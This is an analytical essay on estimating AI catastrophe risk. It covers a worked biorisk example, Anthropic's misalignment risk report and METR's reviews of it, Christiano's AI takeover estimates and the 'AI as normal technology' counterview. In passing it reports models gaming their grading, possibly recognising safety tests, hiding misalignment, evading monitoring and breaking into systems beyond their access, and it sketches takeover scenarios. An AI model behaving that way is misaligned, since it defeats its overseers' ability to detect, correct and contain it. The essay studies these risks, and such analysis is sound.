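A capability threshold can indicate danger before any near miss, but it covers only what an AI model can do. A quantitative risk model also includes who has access, how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. This example uses invented numbers for biological attacks. An uncertainty factor of 10 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between one-tenth and ten times the estimate.

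| Step | Estimate | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to get a model's help each year | 10 | 10 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | 3 |
| Share of those who can make a weapon with the model's help | 1% | 10 |
| Share of weapons that cause an epidemic | 10% | 5 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 1 million | 10 |

Multiplying the first four estimates gives one epidemic per thousand years, and including the last gives 1,000 deaths a year. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty factor is

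exp √[(ln 10)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 10)²] ≈ 85

The 95% range therefore runs from about 12 to 85,000 deaths a year. High values raise the average to about 13,000, or 13 times the central estimate.

A perfect capability evaluation would remove all uncertainty from the third step, but it would only reduce the uncertainty in the overall risk estimate from a factor of 85 to about 44, because we still wouldn't know how many people try or how many would die. The trend in risk is easier to estimate than its level, because if a new model doubled the share who could make a weapon and nothing else changed, the risk would double wherever in that range it had started.

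For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on models and on orders of synthetic DNA.

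The specialists thought that the risk could rise fivefold if AI matched the virologists, and that safeguards could undo most of the increase. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but an OpenAI model did so in 2025.

The greatest uncertainty is about the steps between passing that test and causing an epidemic. Good advice on a failed experiment doesn't give a beginner manual skill, and it is unclear how many people want to start an epidemic. A decade without such an epidemic would only slightly favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, because the chance of seeing none in ten years is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

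Estimates of financial damage are also uncertain. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

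Anthropic's risk report uses a similar chain for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. These are three of its main claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without detection.
- It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that the company has missed.
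- If they do, it is "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

The second claim rests on weaker claims about earlier models, the training process and Anthropic's tests, two of which are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but much less so if they share a flaw, for example if a model can recognise most of the tests behind them.

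To illustrate how the three claims work together with hypothetical numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of strong covert capabilities, a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.16%. If the chance of strong covert capabilities rises to 90% in later models, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 0.72%. Keeping it at 0.16% would require safeguards that fail about 9% of the time instead of 40%.

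METR's review of this part of the report suggests that the real argument depends on capability in much the same way. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

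METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company reviewed its work. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to METR than the public evidence had suggested.

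METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 relied in part on the model's limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). It found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields.

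That argument gets weaker with each generation of models. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, though it still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

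So METR's agreement is reassuring about the risk in July 2026 but not about the trend. If the risk was low mainly because capability was limited, it will rise as capability grows unless alignment or safeguards improve fast enough to compensate. They may, and Anthropic's newest models did misbehave less in its tests. But if the methods can't be trusted to detect a higher risk, a future rating of "low" would be weak evidence that alignment or safeguards had improved enough. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web.

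### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent training AI on human feedback, headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

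Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continued as fast as possible. For the next year alone, he said the risk was nearer 10% than 1%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That estimate allows for some slowing down, and he thought the one-year risk would be significantly higher at full speed.

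He explains his reasons most clearly in a long interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers will have superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year. If the whole 10% comes from that possibility, he is assuming roughly a 30% chance of takeover once such a system exists, though the true figure may differ because the one-in-three chance assumes no slowdown. A reader who doubts either number could reject the 10%.

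The argument for the second number begins with training. Developers reward models for high scores, and models are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports this worry from the lectures. Christiano thinks better graders will help for a few more generations, but that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A company that noticed the danger might be unable to wait, because rivals could steal its model or methods. Keeping the system in a data centre would not be enough either, because it could still learn most of what it needed to outcompete people.

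These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. A year without a takeover wouldn't refute Christiano's estimates. The chance of such a year is 90% if the risk is 10% and 99% if it is 1%, so it would shift the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1.

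### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a very different conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will be similarly slow to restructure around AI.

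"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because laws, liability and ordinary caution make people test a system before they rely on it. It argues that an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone let it run a power grid. Self-driving cars fit this account well, since companies spent years on supervised testing and Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one serious accident.

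Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. A system with high test scores still needs money, equipment and permission to act, and people can withhold or limit these. Defenders can also use AI. For misuse, they favour protections outside the model, such as email filters against fraud, because a model can't reliably detect its user's intent. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than rely on forecasts of one.

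Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for harms that require wide adoption in hospitals, banks or public services. It is weaker for AI companies' own use of AI, because a developer can give a new model access to its code and computers months before customers see it, without waiting for a regulator's approval or for the economy to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that these companies are institutions too, and that audits and limits on access can apply inside them.

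### The term they disagree about

The main disagreement is about the exposure term in the formula for expected harm. Both sides agree about severity, since they accept that a takeover would be terrible. They disagree about how fast capabilities will grow, but agreeing on every test score would not settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems get the opportunity to do catastrophic harm from people, who grant it gradually and with conditions. Christiano expects a sufficiently capable system to obtain that opportunity for itself, by breaking into computers or outmanoeuvring people. In his view, exposure and capability are not separate factors, because capability creates exposure.

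The break-ins of summer 2026 give some support to both sides. AI models reached systems that nobody had meant to give them access to, as Christiano would expect. But most of them got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords, which ordinary security could have prevented. Break-ins by models in well-secured environments would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view.
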